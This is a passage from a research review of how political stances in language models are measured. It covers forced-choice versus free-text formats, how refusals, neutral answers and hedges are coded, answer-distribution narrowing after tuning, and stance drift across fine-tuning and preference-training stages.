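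If forcing only reveals a hidden preference, the forced answer should follow the content of the question and stay the same in other tasks that require taking a side. The first prediction holds to some extent. In *STONIC*, pairwise choices followed the ratings even though each pair appeared in both orders. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found similar regularity when four model families, each in two settings, chose between drugs, policies or software packages described by four attributes, such as safety and effectiveness. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. Each option appeared equally often as A and as B, so a preference for a letter can't explain this. But politeness gives a model no reason to avoid these choices, so they show that forced answers can be systematic without showing that forcing uncovers hidden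 political views.

The second part does not hold for many political statements. In Röttger and colleagues' comparison, both the multiple-choice questions and the essay prompts required models to take a side, so politeness can't explain why about a third of the majority answers changed from agreement to disagreement. At least one of the two formats must itself have influenced the answers.

The view that forcing creates the preference doesn't fit all the data either. Both models stayed in the same quarter of the Political Compass under ten wordings, which is hard to explain if the format alone produced their answers. A general habit of agreeing or disagreeing could contribute, but GPT-3.5 also stayed there when the earlier study negated the statements. Other comparisons of closed and open formats have given mixed results. According to *GYROval*, a spot check of GPT-4's free answers to two-option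 dilemmas found five of six balanced, while another study found that cultural differences in models' answers became stronger without fixed options.

The disagreement becomes smaller if the answer varies by issue. Röttger and colleagues found that contradictions between wordings clustered on some statements, while on others the models gave the same opinion however they were asked. On the stable statements, a forced choice probably reflects a lean that the model also expresses elsewhere. On the others, a slight influence from the format is enough to determine which side the model picks. Of the 100 unforced answers that the researchers read, 22 argued for only one side, and these would allow a direct test. If forcing reveals opinions that politeness hides, the forced choice on the same statement should nearly always match the side the model had argued for.

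When the two formats disagree, we can't tell from that alone which is right. In multiple-choice answers, a model may favor certain letters or positions, or tend to agree, while in free text it may tend to balance its answer or object. A model's written explanation of its choice doesn't reliably settle the question. Freedman and Toni also asked their models to name the attribute that mattered most, and the answer matched the one inferred from the pattern of choices only 61.0% of the time.

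The right format therefore depends on how the model will be used. A claim about how a chatbot discusses immigration needs evidence from free text, preferably written in response to requests that don't demand a stance. If a company has a model choose between job applicants, the choice is the behaviour that matters, and the model's balanced essay on fair hiring may be poor evidence of how it chooses.

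## How should refusals, neutral answers and hedges be counted?

When a chatbot can answer a political question in its own words, it often takes no side. Anyone comparing it with its base model then has to decide how to count those neutral answers. Depending on that choice, the same set of answers can show support for a policy falling, rising or staying level.

### Answers without a clear side

When a researcher asks a model whether the government should cap rents and the model doesn't give a plain yes or no, four kinds of answer are common.

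| Answer | Example | What a coder learns about the model's position on rent caps |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "As an AI, I have no opinions on this." | Nothing |
| Balanced survey | Arguments for caps, then arguments against | Nothing, unless one side gets more space or better arguments |
| Hedged lean | "Caps can reduce building, but on balance they seem worthwhile." | A weak lean towards support |
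| Midpoint position | "Cap yearly increases, but let landlords set the rent for new tenants." | A moderate position |

Many studies would put all four under "neutral", although the last two contain a position on rent caps.

An answer can disclaim an opinion and still argue for only one side. At least 17 of the 100 unforced answers that Röttger and colleagues read did both. A coder who stops at the disclaimer would record those 17 as neutral. It is safer to record separately whether the model disclaims an opinion and which side the rest of the text favours.

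Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem, because a model can choose "neither agree nor disagree" either to avoid taking a position or to express a moderate view. Researchers can distinguish the two by offering both a middle option that describes a policy, such as "keep the present rules", and a "no opinion" option.

### Three codings of the same answers

Here is an invented example in which a base model and its tuned version answer 100 questions about policies.

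| | Support | Oppose | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 37 | 3 |
| Tuned model | 50 | 28 | 22 |

A researcher can treat neutral answers as a separate category, drop them, or score them as the midpoint between support and opposition.

| Coding | Figure reported | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own category | Support as a share of all answers | 60% | 50% |
| Drop | Support as a share of answers that take a side | 62% | 64% |
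| Midpoint | Support minus opposition, in points | +23 | +22 |

Tuning seems to have reduced support by 10 points if neutral answers are kept as a separate category, raised it by 2 if they are dropped, and left it almost unchanged if they are scored as the midpoint. All three figures are correct, but the last two depend on different assumptions. Dropping neutral answers assumes that the model would have split on those questions as it did on the others, while midpoint scoring assumes an even split. Keeping them as a category needs no such assumption, but the researcher then has to report the shares of support, opposition and neutral answers. A reader who sees only the fall in support from 60% to 50% would think the model had turned against the policies, when opposition fell as well.

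The midpoint score also combines two quantities. If $n$ is the share of neutral answers and $d$ is the share of support among the rest, then

$$\text{net support} = (1-n)(2d-1)$$

The score multiplies how often a model takes a side by how strongly it leans when it does. This gives 0.97 × 0.237 = 0.23 for the base model and 0.78 × 0.282 = 0.22 for the tuned model. The tuned model takes a side about a fifth less often but leans about a fifth more strongly when it does. These changes nearly cancel, so the score is almost the same even though the model's behaviour has changed a good deal.

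If the neutral answers hide a lean, the totals can't show how large it is. The tuned model's support would be 72% if it had supported the policy in all 22 neutral cases, and 50% if it had opposed the policy in all of them. For the base model, the range is only 60 to 63%.

The totals don't show which answers changed, either. Perhaps 10 supporting and 9 opposing answers became neutral and none changed sides, but the totals would be the same if 19 supporting answers had become neutral and 9 opposing ones had become supporting. A table comparing the base and tuned models' answers to each question would distinguish these cases. In the first case, the tuned model would be neutral on 24% of the questions the base model opposed and 17% of those it supported. This alone would raise support among the non-neutral answers from 62% to 64%.

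Hedges can have a larger effect than the choice of coding. Suppose that 12 of the tuned model's 22 neutral answers are hedged but lean to one side, 9 towards support and 3 towards opposition. If the researcher counts those 12 as taking a side, the totals become 59 in support, 31 opposed and 10 neutral, and the fall in support shrinks from 10 points to 1.

The studies described so far did not all code refusals and neutral answers the same way. Santurkar and colleagues dropped refusals but scored "Neither" as the midpoint, while Bhatia and colleagues kept neutrality as a category. Shen and colleagues used an even split over all the options, which gives the same average as the midpoint but a much wider spread. Two studies could therefore reach different conclusions about a model that gave identical answers in both.

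### Neutral answers before and after tuning

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, measured how often base and tuned models give neutral answers. Their benchmark, WorldPOLL, contains 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, with 100 posts from the ruling side and 100 from the opposition in each country. They filtered out greetings and uncontroversial posts and translated the rest into English where necessary.

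Each model answered five multiple-choice prompts about every post. The prompts asked whether the model was aligned with the politician's view, favoured it, found it compatible with its usual responses, agreed with it or supported it. The options were versions of support, oppose, neutral and not sure. "Not sure" meant that the post was too unclear to judge. "Neutral" meant that the view was understandable but the model was not clearly for or against it, so a neutral answer could reflect either reticence or a moderate position.

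For three matched pairs, the researchers compared the neutral answers and the agreement across the five prompts.

| Model | Version | Neutral answers | Agreement, all answers | Agreement without neutral and unsure answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 3.1% | 60.8% | 67.8% |
| | Tuned | 22.1% | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| | Tuned | 11.4% | 61.7% | 73.9% |
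| Qwen2.5 14B | Base | 5.1% | 56.5% | 63.0% |
| | Tuned | 16.2% | 54.2% | 70.3% |

Neutral answers became more common in all three model families. Gemma's consistency drops sharply when neutral and unsure answers are counted, but not when they are left out. Osman and colleagues conclude that many of the disagreements are between a neutral answer and one that takes a side, and fewer are between support and opposition.

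Part of Gemma's drop in agreement may occur because answers spread over more categories match less often by chance. In the invented example, two answers drawn at random from the base model's totals match 50% of the time, compared with 38% for the tuned model. Without the neutral answers, they match 53% and 54% of the time. Agreement could therefore fall by 12 points even if the model answered at random both before and after tuning. The invented totals aren't Gemma's, but its results are similar, since its agreement fell by 11 points with neutral answers included and stayed nearly constant with them excluded.

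The researchers suggest that neutral answers increased because developers encourage political neutrality. The order of the options may also explain the increase. All five prompts listed support first, opposition second, neutrality third and "not sure" last. A base model that tends to choose early options would rarely answer "neutral", and tuning could raise the figure just by weakening that tendency. This makes the base Llama's 0% suspicious, since it would otherwise mean that the model had a clear view on every post. Shuffling the options would show how much of the increase remains without the effect of order.

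Each model also wrote a direct reply to each post and a comment to accompany it, and Gemma 3 27B classified both. Human checkers accepted its classifications for 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments. Osman and colleagues found that few neutral answers stayed neutral across the multiple-choice prompts, replies and comments, and that most positions that stayed the same were for or against. This is weak evidence that the neutrality was superficial, because the prompt for replies included instructions to express a clear opinion and not to refuse merely because the post was political.

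To find out why the formats disagreed, two annotators read 30 cases chosen from the six most common patterns of disagreement, with three assessments per case. Of the 90 assessments, 22 involved weak or qualified agreement or disagreement. In nine, the model cited too little information, in ten it missed the main point, and in five it avoided a political stance. Only three involved a wrong label from the classifying model. The cases are too few and too selectively chosen to give general rates, but they suggest that hedges cause more trouble than refusals.

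Reticence can also be misclassified. A summary of what one of DeepSeek's models opposed in Ukrainian posts lists "taking political stances", apparently because the model's reluctance to take sides was counted as opposition to the posts.

Some conclusions hold however refusals, neutral answers and hedges are counted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4 and opposed 17 of the 100 posts from Russia's ruling side. For the Russian opposition, it supported 42 and opposed 2. The model is more favourable to the opposition by all three measures: it supported 42% against 4% of all posts, and 95% against 19% of the posts on which it consistently took a side, and its net support was +40 against −13. But the 19% is based on only 21 posts, so a study that drops the posts without a consistent side should always report how many remain.

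### Refusal, avoidance and reasonable pluralism

"Neutral" can also cover quite different ways of not taking a side. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that a model can only approximate neutrality, because moderate views are political positions too and staying silent tends to favour the stronger side. They describe four approximations that apply to a single answer:

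- **Refusal:** the model declines to respond.
- **Avoidance:** the model gives a related reply that doesn't answer the question. Asked what share of the budget should go to schools, for instance, it gives the ages of the children who attend them.
- **Reasonable pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable viewpoints.
- **Output transparency:** the model takes a side and labels its answer as biased.

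In their notation, $M(x)$ is the model's response to input $x$. A refusal is $M(x) = \emptyset$, and reasonable pluralism is a set of viewpoints $\{y_1, \dots, y_m\}$. Avoidance is a response whose distance in meaning from the answer the user wanted, $y^*$, exceeds a threshold $k$. The coder still has to make the difficult decisions about where to set $k$ and which viewpoints are reasonable.

An answer that opens with "As an AI, I have no opinions" is a refusal if it stops there, but it is closer to reasonable pluralism if it goes on to review the arguments.

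In early 2025, Fisher and colleagues used these categories to classify the answers of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's R1. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to questions about political opinions. Llama took a side without labelling the answer as biased in 8.1% of cases, and R1 did so in 20.8%. These rates describe the assistants of that period, and all four models now have successors.

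The researchers also asked about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they thought a direct answer was appropriate. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of these questions directly. Claude gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of them and avoided another 16.7%.

GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own. Two people checked 15 outputs from each set of questions, with an agreement rate of 75%. Errors of that size could easily explain a difference of a few points between models, but probably not the contrast between GPT-4o and Claude on human rights.

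If GPT-4o's figures are roughly right, a "neutral" answer from such a model usually described a range of views rather than refusing to answer. An answer of this kind can still favor one side through the number, order or quality of its arguments, and a single "neutral" label doesn't record this.

Fisher and colleagues warn that a model becomes biased overall if it refuses only one side's questions. Researchers can check for this by counting neutral answers separately for left-wing and right-wing statements. A model that supports left-wing proposals but stays neutral on right-wing ones leans left, even if each neutral answer looks fair on its own.

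### What developers ask for

Most changes in survey answers are side effects of post-training, but developers aim for neutrality deliberately. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of October 27, 2025, OpenAI asks the model to give relevant context on moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, generally without taking a stance. OpenAI makes exceptions for fundamental human rights, and the model should state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

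In one example, a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action. OpenAI accepts either a short summary of both sides or the reply "I don't have any opinions on that" with an offer to present various perspectives. A study that separates disclaimers from balanced summaries would code these two answers differently. OpenAI does not accept a refusal to discuss a topic because it is controversial, and describes such a refusal as a form of agenda in itself.

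Neutrality is only a default. The model should answer as an opponent of affirmative action if an application's developer tells it to, and it should write a one-sided argument if a user asks for one.

In another example relevant to forced-choice surveys, a user insists that the model must pick a side, and the acceptable answer is to flip an imaginary coin and announce "YES". If the model really chose at random, its answer would give no information about which way it leans. If it learned to copy the example literally, it would always answer "yes", and the researcher would record a habit of agreeing.

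On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency. It removed most of the detailed guidance on style but kept the instruction to approach questions objectively, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what the person seems to want to hear. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the new version with an older one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Infobae also reports OpenAI's caution that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

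OpenAI also tests its models for neutrality. The test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grading model looks for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing political questions without a valid reason. Because both opinions and unjustified refusals count as bias, a model does best on most contested questions by giving a balanced overview of the different views.

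GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of two earlier models, GPT-4o and o3. Refusals were rare. When OpenAI found bias, the models were usually stating personal opinions, giving one-sided coverage or amplifying the user's slant. Charged liberal prompts made the models less neutral than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI was testing its own products, and the grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models being tested.

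A model may not follow its developer's published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' rules, focusing on cases where a developer's own model acted as judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's rules (its constitution), and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 did less well at avoiding political manipulation. The two scores are based on different rules and judges, so they don't show which model is more neutral.

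In early 2025, Anthropic relied partly on another method, system prompts, which are instructions the model receives before the conversation begins. Fisher and colleagues describe these prompts as telling the model to avoid subjective political questions. Reticence caused by a system prompt depends on the product, so a researcher who sends questions to the same model without the prompt may get opinions that an ordinary user wouldn't see.

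### Is reticence a response style or a value?

Reticence about rent caps fits the definition of a response style. Because it favours neither side, it isn't a value on rent caps. But a model's reticence can depend on what the question is about. A model may stay neutral on euthanasia and yet say plainly that slavery was wrong. To do that, it has to distinguish contested issues from uncontested ones, which a habit of choosing the middle option doesn't require.

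Many judges think they shouldn't discuss their political opinions in public. This is a value about how judges should behave, and it doesn't reveal how a particular judge votes. A model could likewise have a stable disposition, tied to its role as an assistant, to let users form their own opinions on contested questions. OpenAI gives essentially this reason for its policy, describing forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy.

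A value of this kind and a mere habit of staying neutral should lead to different answers in several situations.

| Situation | Value about the assistant's role | Habit of staying neutral |
|---|---|---|
| The question has little reasonable dispute | A plain answer | Still a survey or a disclaimer |
| The user asks for a one-sided essay | A one-sided essay | Counter-arguments appear anyway |
| The format changes | Neutral wherever the model can decline to take a side | Neutral only where familiar wording or a middle option triggers the habit |
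| The question is whether assistants should share political opinions | "No", with the same position when the question is reversed | No consistent position |

GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on nearly all political questions but answered most of the human rights questions directly, so it seems to have been neutral mainly on contested questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave several viewpoints on human rights questions, which looks more like a habit applied too widely, though it may have treated more of these rights as contested. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes social security and paid holidays, and people disagree about what governments owe their citizens in these areas.

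The evidence is mixed on whether models stay neutral when the question format changes. GPT-4's reluctance to pick an option on the Political Compass Test and GPT-4o's steady "no preference" in Khan and colleagues' study suggest a disposition that doesn't depend on a particular wording. But the smaller models in WorldPOLL often switched between staying neutral and taking a side when the prompt changed. A model can also learn neutral phrasing by imitating another chatbot's conversations, as may have happened in the WildChat case, without learning when neutrality is appropriate.

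None of these studies tested the last situation in the table. A researcher could ask a model whether it agrees with the statements "AI assistants should share their political opinions" and "AI assistants should keep their political opinions to themselves", then check whether its answers match what it does when users ask about rent caps or immigration. A match would be good evidence that the model has a value about the assistant's role.

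Whichever explanation is right, such neutrality doesn't make the model a political centrist. A model that stops giving opinions on immigration after tuning hasn't adopted moderate views on it, but midpoint coding would give it the same score as a model that had.

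## Is a narrower spread of answers a change of values?

When a polling firm asks a thousand people about immigration, their answers vary because they disagree. A tuned model asked the same question a thousand times will often pick one option nearly every time. Its answers then look much less like the public's than its base model's did. This can happen without any change in which option the model picks most often, so it isn't necessarily a change of opinion.

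### Total variation distance

A common measure of how far apart two answer distributions are is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

Here $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of option $i$ in the two distributions. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. Unlike OpinionQA's representativeness measure, this measure ignores how far apart the options lie on a scale.

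Suppose a survey asks whether the country should increase immigration, keep it at the present level or reduce it. The figures are invented.

| | Increase | Keep | Reduce | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0 |
| Base model | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.05 |
| Tuned model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.58 |
| Tuned model with another favourite | 1% | 98% | 1% | 0.63 |
| Even split | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.08 |

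Tuning raises the distance between the model's answers and the people's from 0.05 to 0.58, although "increase" is the leading option for the people and for both versions of the model. If tuning had also changed the model's leading option to "keep", the distance would be 0.63. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from the narrower spread of answers, and the measure hardly depends on which option the model most often chooses.

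A model that always gives the same answer has a distance of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the share of people who give that answer. In this example, its distance is at least 0.60 whichever answer it gives. A model that splits its answers evenly has a distance of 0.08, even if its answers don't depend on the question. This matters for base models, whose answers to multiple-choice questions were almost evenly split when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the order of the options.

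Narrowing also affects scores that measure which way a model leans. If a researcher subtracts the share for "reduce" from the share for "increase", the base model scores +20 and the tuned model +97. Both versions lean toward "increase", although the difference between their scores looks like a large political shift.

### Describing a spread without producing it

In the main experiments of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, the prompt stated how often each answer should appear, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, or 1 and 5 equally often but never 2, 3 or 4. The researchers called GPT-4o 200 times for each target distribution and asked for one answer per call.

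GPT-4o answered A all 200 times. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. It was therefore responding to the instruction, but as if the larger percentage marked the correct answer. On the other target, it always answered 1, never 2, 3 or 4.

The model did much better when it could give the whole distribution in one reply, either as a list of 20 answers or as percentages. Both methods came within 0.03 of the targets on average, compared with 0.52 for one answer per call. The items in the lists came in nearly the same order each time, so they weren't 20 independent draws. When the researchers asked for a list of only one item, the model failed again.

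They then compared base and tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five such targets. With tuning, the average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5. The base models also did poorly on the two uneven five-option targets, which all three missed by 0.30 or more. On one target, however, a 70/30 split, tuning reduced Llama's distance from 0.15 to 0.02.

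OLMo-2's developer published a version of the model from each stage of training, and the average distance grew from each version to the next. It was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO, and 0.442 after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The base models saw three example questions with answers before each task, while the tuned models saw none, so the prompts could explain part of the difference. To check this, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and gradually added the weight changes from tuning to a base model. In Qwen2.5, the distance from the targets rose from 0.198 with no change to 0.459 with the full change, and to 0.519 with 125% of it. The average probability of the leading answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. This is good evidence that tuning itself causes the narrowing. Continued training mainly on code didn't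 have this effect, since the resulting version of Qwen2.5 was slightly closer to the targets than the base model.

None of these targets is an opinion. A model that is told to answer B 30% of the time and doesn't has failed to follow an instruction about randomness, and the growing distance in OLMo-2 is no evidence of what the model favours on immigration.

The same study did test opinions, though only with tuned models. GPT-4o answered 100 OpinionQA questions as 100 invented people, each with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. The distance between the pooled answers and the real public's was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the researchers asked the model directly for the distribution of the public's answers. They also repeated 100 pairings of a person and a question 50 times each, and the model gave the same answer every time for 57 of them.

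Giving one answer per person isn't a fault in itself, since a real respondent also gives one answer. But people with the same six traits still disagree with each other. If 70% of them hold one view and the model gives that view for all of them, the simulated survey leaves out the views of the other 30%.

### Answering like the public and estimating its answers

*Emulate or Estimate?* compares the two tasks in three pairs of base and tuned models, using 59 questions about economics that Pew asked Americans in 2019. In the first, emulation, a model wrote 100 free-text answers to each question as a survey participant, and a judge model matched them to Pew's four options. In the second, estimation, the model predicted the percentage of respondents who chose each option. The researchers did this for the whole public and for six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes.

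The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better at emulation in every comparison, and the tuned models were generally better at estimation, though the base and tuned 7B models were about equal. Tuning therefore didn't remove what the models knew about public opinion.

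The base models scored about the same as an even split over the four options would (0.271), which weakens their result. They did clearly better than an even split on the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the answers are on the scale (0.42 to 0.46, against 0.58). A preference for letters or positions can't explain that advantage, because the models never saw the options in this task. However, the judge could place only 79 to 87% of the base models' answers, and its decisions matched a human annotator's on 74% of a sample.

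The tuned models gave more similar answers, with about 8 to 14 times as much overlap in two-word phrases between them, even though the researchers set the sampling temperature to 1.5 to make the answers more varied.

Tuned models also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70%. Narrowing alone can produce this exaggeration, though stereotyped beliefs about the groups could also explain it. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. A model that always gives each group's majority answer would show 100% and 0% support, widening the difference from 20 points to 100. If the groups are equal in size, total support stays at 50%, so a researcher who looks only at the total would miss the change.

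The researchers say they can't yet tell whether the tuned models are playing an assistant who plays a Democrat, or whether tuning has made all their output less varied.

### Separating sharpness from direction

Temperature gives a precise way to describe pure narrowing. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1/11, the base model's 45/30/25 from the invented example becomes about 98.7/1.1/0.2, close to the tuned model's answers. For any two options,

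$$\log\frac{q_1}{q_2} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

where $p$ is the probability before the change and $q$ the probability after it. Because $T$ is positive, the sign never changes. Lowering the temperature can turn a slight preference into a near certainty, but it can't put a different option in the lead.

Researchers have used the reverse operation to estimate how much of a gap is due to sharpness. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) looked for the temperature that brought each model closest to the human answers. On opinion surveys, this helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but helped Llama 3 70B much less. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that, for a Llama model, using one temperature for all questions reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.17, and choosing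 the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11.

These reductions are an upper limit on how much of the distance sharpness explains, because a high temperature also brings a model closer to the public when its most frequent answer differs from the public's. In the immigration example, "reduce" is the least popular option. A model that gives this answer 98% of the time has a distance of 0.73 from the public, and flattening its answers to an even split lowers the distance to 0.08.

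### Does tuning keep the favourite or replace it?

Both happen, at least on questions that aren't about opinions. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree." For that prompt, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of people's first answers in an older study. Parikh then compared open models before and after tuning. In 56 to 68% of the 96 categories, the base models already ranked the overall favourite first among the likely answers. Supervised fine-tuning left this share at 68% in the largest model but raised the favourite's average probability among those answers from 0.44 to 0.58, so the effect there was mostly sharpening.

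The same model shows the opposite when asked to pick any word. The base version never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. Number choices can change in the same way. For one pair of models in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, the base version's most likely answer was 17, with a probability of 0.178, while the tuned version's was 15, at 0.993.

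*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reports a loss of spread in survey answers that isn't just sharpening. Models predicted how individual people in 12 countries had answered the World Values Survey from a short description of each person. Ziaei used each model's most probable answer, which changing the temperature doesn't affect. The standard deviation of the answers from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B was 1.22 times that of the human answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose only from 50.3% to 51.2%.

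The leading answer must therefore have changed for many of the described people. The base model received its prompt in a different form, which may account for some of this change. The task was to predict other people's views, so the new answers show that the model's guesses about people became more uniform, not that its own values changed.

A researcher who wanted to show that tuning changed what a model itself favours would have to compare its leading answer to each question before and after tuning. The useful questions are those where the base model clearly preferred one side in every option order, since a model that splits its answers 34/33/33 has no clear preference. If tuning only widens existing leads, the same side stays ahead. If tuning adds noise, some leads change, but about equally in both directions. If tuning changes the model's values, most of the leads that change on an issue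 should move towards the same side, even when the researcher rewords the statements to say the opposite. Neither *Emulate or Estimate?* nor the study of stated distributions reports a count of these changes.

Without it, lost sampling ability could account for all of a measured loss of representativeness. In the immigration example, lost sampling ability does account for all of it, and even if the favourite answer had changed, it would account for 0.53 of the 0.58 increase.

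### Would a respondent with values answer any differently?

One could reply that a respondent with values would give a single firm answer. Someone who supports more immigration doesn't answer "reduce" a quarter of the time. The spread in a survey comes from differences between people, so there is little reason to expect it from one respondent, and a base model that produces it is more like a crowd than a person.

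This is a good reason not to treat low representativeness as evidence against values. But firmness isn't evidence for values either, because tuned models are just as firm where no value is involved. GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared repeated answers to the same prompts across 15 tasks, including summaries, maths and code. Two tuned versions of Olmo 3 kept only 34% and 38% of the base model's variety in meaning. On some tasks, part of the loss came from the tuned models giving fewer wrong answers. A tendency to settle on one answer, whatever the subject, fits the definition of a response style.

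If tuning raises the share of a model's answers that support more immigration from 45% to 98%, users will hear that view about twice as often, even if the model gained no new preference. Whether this counts as a firmer value depends on whether the model gives the same answer when the question is reworded.

In the OpinionQA test with invented people, GPT-4o's answers varied more when the researchers changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the person's description in the prompt. The average entropy of repeated answers, which is 0 if they never vary, rose from 9% of its maximum to about 35%. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The result shows that 50 identical answers to one prompt can depend on how the researcher wrote that prompt. It doesn't show how stable GPT-4o's own answers would be, because the model was speaking for other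 people.

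## At which stage of training do the answers change?

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant can't show which part of post-training changed the answers, so Bhatia and colleagues trained models themselves, saved copies during training and asked every copy the same questions.

### Following a model through training

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. The researchers rephrased the prompts as questions, dropped purely factual ones such as "What is the current immigration rate?", and drew 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, climate change and the death penalty. Each copy of a model wrote five free-text answers to each of the 550 questions.

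GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Besides checking a sample by hand, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 25,000 answers, and it chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of them. Averaged over a topic $T$, the estimates give three shares that add up to one. If $v_t(T)_s$ is the share of stance $s$ at step $t$, the drift magnitude between two points in training is

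$$M_s = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

Drift time measures how early in a training stage the change happens. It is the fraction of the stage's training steps a model takes to come within the margin of error of the highest or lowest share it reaches in that stage. If support rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and comes within the margin of error of 0.50 after 600 of 6,000 steps, the drift magnitude is +0.20 and the drift time is 0.1.

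### Two datasets, two kinds of change

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train four base models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3, on either WildChat or Alpaca. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38 with WildChat but by only 0.01 with Alpaca. With Alpaca, the share of supportive answers rose by 0.15 instead, so the share of opposing answers must have fallen by about 0.16.

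The drift time with WildChat was 0.09. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 500 steps out of about 6,000, so this corresponds roughly to the first saved copy, and the model may have changed even sooner.

To explain the contrast, the researchers searched both datasets for examples close in meaning to their questions and classified those too. They found that 72.3% of the WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The WildChat answers come from GPT-3.5, which often declined to give opinions. When the researchers examined 500 of the neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. If that sample is typical, about 45% of the relevant WildChat examples are refusals, and the model seems to have copied this way of responding.

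It is harder to say what the model learned from Alpaca. Alpaca's answers come from text-davinci-003, which resembled liberals and moderates in OpinionQA, so the extra support for immigration could reflect a political lean. It could also reflect an agreeable tone, and Bhatia and colleagues mention earlier findings that synthetic datasets are often too agreeable. The death penalty could serve as a reversed item because supporting it is the right-wing position. Only an agreeable model should become more supportive of both the death penalty and immigration. Bhatia and colleagues say the tendency to support extends to their other topics, which fits an agreeable tone better, but they give figures for this stage only for immigration.

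The datasets also differ in size and in the kinds of requests they contain. Retraining a model on WildChat without the refusals would show whether they caused the neutral answers.

### Why ordinary preference data carry little stance

Next, Bhatia and colleagues trained the fine-tuned models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO and SimPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. They conclude that this stage changes a model's values little or not at all. These are the drift magnitudes they list for UltraFeedback:

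| Topic | PPO, support | PPO, neutral | DPO, support | DPO, neutral | SimPO, support | SimPO, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

"Little" fairly describes some of these changes, but not all. SimPO's change of 0.18 on immigration is larger than the 0.15 that Llama gained from Alpaca. Neutral answers also became less common in all nine cases, so preference training may have undone some of the reticence learned from WildChat. With PPO and SimPO, nearly all the lost neutral answers turned into support, whereas with DPO, most of those on immigration and climate turned into opposition.

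Still, there is a good reason to expect small changes of stance from such data. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

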